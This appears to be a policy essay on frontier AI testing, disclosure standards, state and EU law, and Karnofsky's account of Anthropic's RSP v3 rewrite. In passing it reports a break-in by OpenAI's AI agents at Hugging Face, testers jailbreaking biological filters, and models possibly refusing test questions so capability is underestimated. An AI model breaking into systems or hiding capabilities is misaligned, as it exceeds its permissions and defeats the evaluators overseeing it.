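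But the public cannot judge who was right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that its release could help other developers move faster. METR was able to state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected them. It added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

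OpenAI also brought in METR to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at the AI company Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. A dispute at OpenAI in October showed how much such work depends on employees feeling free to talk. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

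The researchers disputed this. Korbak said he was told he had been fired for the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

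OpenAI gave few details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. Either way, the episode could make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Auditors learn about rushed tests mainly from records and from people who were there, so fewer candid conversations would lower q, the chance in the earlier formula that somebody exposes a light test.

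### A standard for reporting tests

STREAM is the most developed standard for disclosing dangerous-capability tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set it out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in consultation with 23 experts. Two of its eight authors worked at METR. The standard covers the question sets that developers use to test chemical and biological knowledge, and includes a three-page template.

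Three of STREAM's requirements deal with elicitation. A developer should name the exact version of the model it tested, state which safety measures were active and how it adapted to them, and describe its elicitation techniques in enough detail. A model's score of 30 percent on a biology test could be reassuring, or it could mean that the model had been trained to refuse half the questions. A report that follows STREAM should let a reader tell which is true.

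Other items help readers spot a rushed or weak test. The developer should report how many times it ran the evaluation, how uncertain the results are and what happened under different test conditions. It should say which results would indicate that a dangerous capability was present or absent, so that a high score is harder to explain away afterwards. It should also report how long its staff had to interpret the results before launch and any notable disagreements among the staff. If publishing a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

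STREAM covers the quality of reporting, so a weak test can satisfy it. A company could score well for disclosure by reporting that its testers made one attempt per question with no fine-tuning. Karnofsky's argument depends on a stronger standard that sets how much testing is enough. Without one, disclosure helps only if customers, journalists or regulators react to a weak test. It also relies on companies answering honestly, since nobody has to check their answers.

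### Three sets of legal rules

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must describe how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much third parties were involved. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

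Adding a $1 million fine to the $500 million penalty in the earlier example leaves the break-even chance of exposure at about 62 percent. SB 53 also holds each company only to its own framework, so a rival with a looser one need not pause when a stricter company does. That gives companies some reason to keep their frameworks vague. The law may have more effect through its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, because a developer that under-tests would have to be careful how it described its testing.

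New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It was not yet in force at the end of 2026 because its start date was 1 January 2027.

The European Union goes furthest, with an AI Act that puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice and submitting a framework to the EU's AI Office. The code requires elicitation strong enough to match realistic attackers and minimise the chance of underestimating a model's capabilities. It also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches and cannot find a qualified evaluator.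 Few qualified evaluators exist, so the second exception could matter a lot.

The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, and set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could impose them on these developers. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. If a light test could bring that fine on top of the example's $500 million, the break-even chance of exposure would fall sharply, from 62 to 28 percent, but would still be well above the example's 10 percent. A regulator might also impose less than the maximum.

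Karnofsky believed in 2026 that no law came close to requiring ambitious safeguards. One reply cited the code's rule on risk acceptance, under which a developer must set criteria for acceptable risk and may go ahead only if its model meets them. On paper this is an if-then commitment with legal force, but the developer proposes the criteria and is the first to judge whether it has met them. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. Karnofsky's statement is too sweeping if it means that no law can stop a launch, but more defensible if it means that no law itself sets a demanding level of safety. How much this distinction matters will depend on how strictly the AI Office interprets companies' criteria.

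### The 2024 timetable, two years on

Karnofsky's example timetable began in September 2024 with one to two years of new voluntary commitments. That largely happened. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time Stelling and colleagues scored them, but six others had not, despite promising to at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

Karnofsky suggested that standards and audits would get more emphasis starting sometime between September 2025 and September 2026. They did. STREAM came slightly before that window, the assurance levels came in January 2026, and embedded evaluators at Anthropic came just after the window closed. But capacity lagged behind the emphasis. Evaluators had no agreed standard for their own work, and the kind of audit that could rule out deception was still being researched.

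In the example timeline, regulation would follow from about September 2026 if the practices had matured by then. The EU published its code in July 2025 and California enacted SB 53 that September, roughly a year earlier than in the example and before anyone had much experience of auditing an AI company. US lawmakers had no proven audit procedure to copy, and California settled for enforcing the developers' own frameworks. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still proposing principles for AI legislation and listed the steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily in the meantime.

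## Karnofsky's 2026 account of pressure inside Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy. He also has a financial stake in the company through his marriage to its president. In February 2025 he began pushing for a rewrite of the policy, and he led the work on version 3.0, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026. He gave his own reasons for the new version the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong. He wrote there that he had felt a developer's incentive to avoid bad findings, which his 2024 paper had not mentioned.

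### What the commitments achieved

Karnofsky thinks the old policy did some good. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to make its models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Its researchers prioritized filters that screen requests and answers about weapons, largely because of pressure from the policy. Other staff had to build these filters into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and get partners to run them too. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the goal was worth all the effort.

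Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the filters would seriously hinder an attacker, because he thought anyone could jailbreak any model with roughly ten hours' work. Other commenters pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had put outside the filters' scope when it announced them. The testers behind the example agreed, but said they had later got past the biological filters too, in about 40 person-hours, and that the problem was fixed after they reported it. So the filters make an attack harder, but perhaps not by much.

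Karnofsky is less sure about security. Some employees thought ASL-3 required protection even against sophisticated colleagues with authorised access to the model weights, and others thought it didn't. He considers the stricter standard unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic would probably have met the looser one without its most prominent new security measure. If staff can read a safeguard requirement in two ways, a company under pressure can choose the easier reading, just as it can with an unclear test result.

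### The grey zone

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 without proof that any model had crossed the tripwire. Its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either.

Anthropic supported a laboratory study, which Karnofsky describes as a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, but it did not settle the matter. In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic wrote that the results "remain ambiguous", especially because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Even a clearly reassuring result would therefore have left doubts about the newer models then on sale. More than nine months after the activation, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

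The activation is good evidence for if-then commitments. Anthropic added safeguards because it could not show the model was safe, as Karnofsky had urged in 2024, rather than waiting for proof of danger. But this was a fairly easy case. Anthropic says the ASL-3 safeguards placed a reasonable burden on its operations, so accepting the worrying interpretation did not mean a long pause. In the earlier worked example, this corresponds to a small D, the cost of delay.

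The grey zone did more damage to Anthropic's plans for persuading others. The company had hoped to use evidence that a model had reached a threshold to press governments and rivals to act, but an ambiguous result is weak evidence for that purpose. Karnofsky now thinks METR's original escape clause, which he had supported, was based on an overestimate of how well tests would inform the world about danger. He also thinks it was a mistake to expect a single "risk line" early enough that companies would reach it before they imposed serious risk, but late enough that the evidence would persuade the world.

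### Pressure over the higher thresholds

The requirements at the next thresholds were much harder to meet. These thresholds included CBRN-4, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-5, which covered models that could dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic had said little about the safeguards they would require, but Karnofsky thinks people generally took them to include protecting the model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

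Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky also thought it would do the public little good, since rivals would carry on. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He adds that he doesn't think the company has "actually made unreasonable calls".

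The pressure Karnofsky describes is on how people interpret results. He does not say that anyone skipped a test, cut one short or put too little effort into elicitation, and he names no decision that the pressure changed. He is also only one insider, and he cited the pressure to argue for a rewrite he had led. However, the admission is unflattering to a company in which he has a stake. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, gave Karnofsky's account some general support by writing that the original approach distorts incentives and people's judgement.

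The LessWrong commenter aysja argued that the pressure should cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself. Karnofsky replied that he had meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives, and compared it to the ordinary reluctance to admit a mistake. That explanation is more innocent, but it may make the problem harder to detect. An auditor might find an executive's instruction to play down a result, but a conscientious employee who gives a borderline score the benefit of the doubt may leave no record.

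### Making a bad result cheaper

Karnofsky's remedy was to reduce the consequences of an adverse finding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis published through GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes the main change. Anthropic had presented the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if necessary. It removed that language from version 3.0. It still promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. It now treats security against state-level thieves as a recommendation for the whole industry.

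Anthropic also dropped a tripwire. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy has only the higher threshold for dramatically faster AI progress, at which Anthropic recommends but does not require that developers provide a strong argument for safety.

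Karnofsky expects Risk Reports to be more honest under these rules. He writes that under the old rules, Anthropic would constantly have had to argue either that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards were good enough. A Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk, "whatever it is".

The worked example shows why this could help. If a bad result no longer causes any delay, thorough testing costs only $10 million and is worth the money whenever the chance of exposure is above 2 percent. No audit or law in the earlier calculations had nearly as large an effect. But the delay was supposed to protect the public while the developer prepared its safeguards.

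Karnofsky wants publicly declared goals to supply some of the pressure instead. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals that he hopes are ambitious but achievable. One is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme do. He thinks most of the old policy's force came from employees knowing that the company had publicly declared a goal and that its leaders supported it. In his view, employees who missed a non-binding goal would still face embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews.

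He had seen a version of this after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. When colleagues discussed changing the filters or exempting a customer, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He also hopes outsiders will compare companies' Risk Reports and Roadmaps and put pressure on those that do poor work. He concedes that nothing in the policy forces a company to make either document good, and that the pressure will depend on how concerned people are about AI risk.

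### Objections and replies

Aysja's main complaint was that Anthropic had dealt with the pressure to understate risk by removing the consequences of admitting it. Without the commitment to pause, Aysja argued, Anthropic was free to deploy very unsafe models. The pressure would not go away either, because the tension between commercial success and safety would grow as AI became more powerful. Aysja also saw the inability to measure the danger as a reason for more caution.

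Karnofsky rejected the idea that stricter commitments are necessarily less reckless. He thought a pause could be right in some circumstances, but had very little confidence that anyone could specify them in advance. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a company that paused alone to look alarmist and to encourage its competitors. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it will have to discuss in its Risk Report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

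His argument is strongest where a pause would achieve little, but it doesn't fully answer aysja. A public statement that a model is dangerous could frighten customers and attract regulators, so Anthropic still has a reason to read unclear results favourably. That reason is probably weaker than it was when such a statement implied stopping work, perhaps for years.

Williams and Freund were more worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". The company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and at the time outside review was compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Karnofsky defended this arrangement by arguing that outside review was risky and untested. A reviewer who criticised Anthropic unfairly would have great credibility, and the company could not easily respond in public about confidential details. He said impartial reviewers were also hard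 to find, partly because Anthropic's employees were potential donors to the nonprofits best suited to the job. He admitted that the threshold for compulsory review should ideally be lower, and that his team's lack of time was part of the reason it was not. METR's work inside Anthropic later that year went beyond what the policy required.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the new policy at first but came to accept it. They reasoned that if Anthropic reached a threshold without the necessary safeguards, it could pause and fall behind, or keep the promise on paper and use its escape clause. Using the clause would give it an incentive to argue that its model added little risk even when that was untrue. They preferred an openly weaker promise with more disclosure, but worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise and skip the disclosure.

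Many people felt betrayed. Habryka wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He gave the example of Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had once scolded a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered that he had been describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sided with Habryka. He thought Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its promises, but should still face consequences for breaking them.

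Karnofsky accepted that these complaints probably had some truth to them, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important decisions because of those promises. The written policy partly supports him, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, and from the second version on, its escape clause covered rivals that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The employees' statements are harder to excuse. Thomas conceded that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic and many of its staff, including him, had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this deserved criticism.

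Habryka also thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objected that the company had used the word "commitment" for something it could change. The word matters for testing because outsiders who believe a developer has bound itself have less reason to demand audits or laws.

### Did the 2024 paper already say this?

Karnofsky says he never saw if-then commitments as a way to make responsible companies slow down alone. Habryka agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent about this, unlike other people at Anthropic. Another commenter disagreed, citing Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, where his definition of the commitments includes the words "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development". The commenter thought it would be odd if that had an unstated exception, "unless other groups are not also delaying".

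Karnofsky replied that his past writing had presented regulation as the route to lower risk and had generally discussed escape clauses too. The 2024 paper does contain a sample escape clause, and a third commenter noted that Karnofsky had not listed a unilateral pause among the benefits. But the paper puts the promise to delay in the definition and the escape clause much later, so a reader could easily have thought the promise had no exceptions.

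Karnofsky has changed his mind about how to set the requirements. He had helped METR propose safeguards based on what would make the risk low, assuming that companies would object to any they could not achieve. He did not expect people to treat the safeguards as hard promises that were very difficult to revise.

Habryka concluded more broadly that "if-then commitments are dead." He thought much of the AI safety community's talent and money, including at METR, had gone into them when it should have gone into direct regulation. Beth Barnes, whom the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduces as METR's founder and chief executive, answered by describing METR's aims without making such commitments central. She said METR tries to keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are, so that a catastrophe does not take the world by surprise. It aims to explain rather than persuade,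 and to be an independent source of expertise that can counterbalance the companies. She thought these aims had been fairly constant, but said she would not be very surprised if she had once emphasised conditional commitments more.

Her colleague Chris Painter welcomed Anthropic's new reporting but saw the rewrite as a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. Mowshowitz quotes a news report in which Painter worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, where danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm because there is no tripwire that could halt development.
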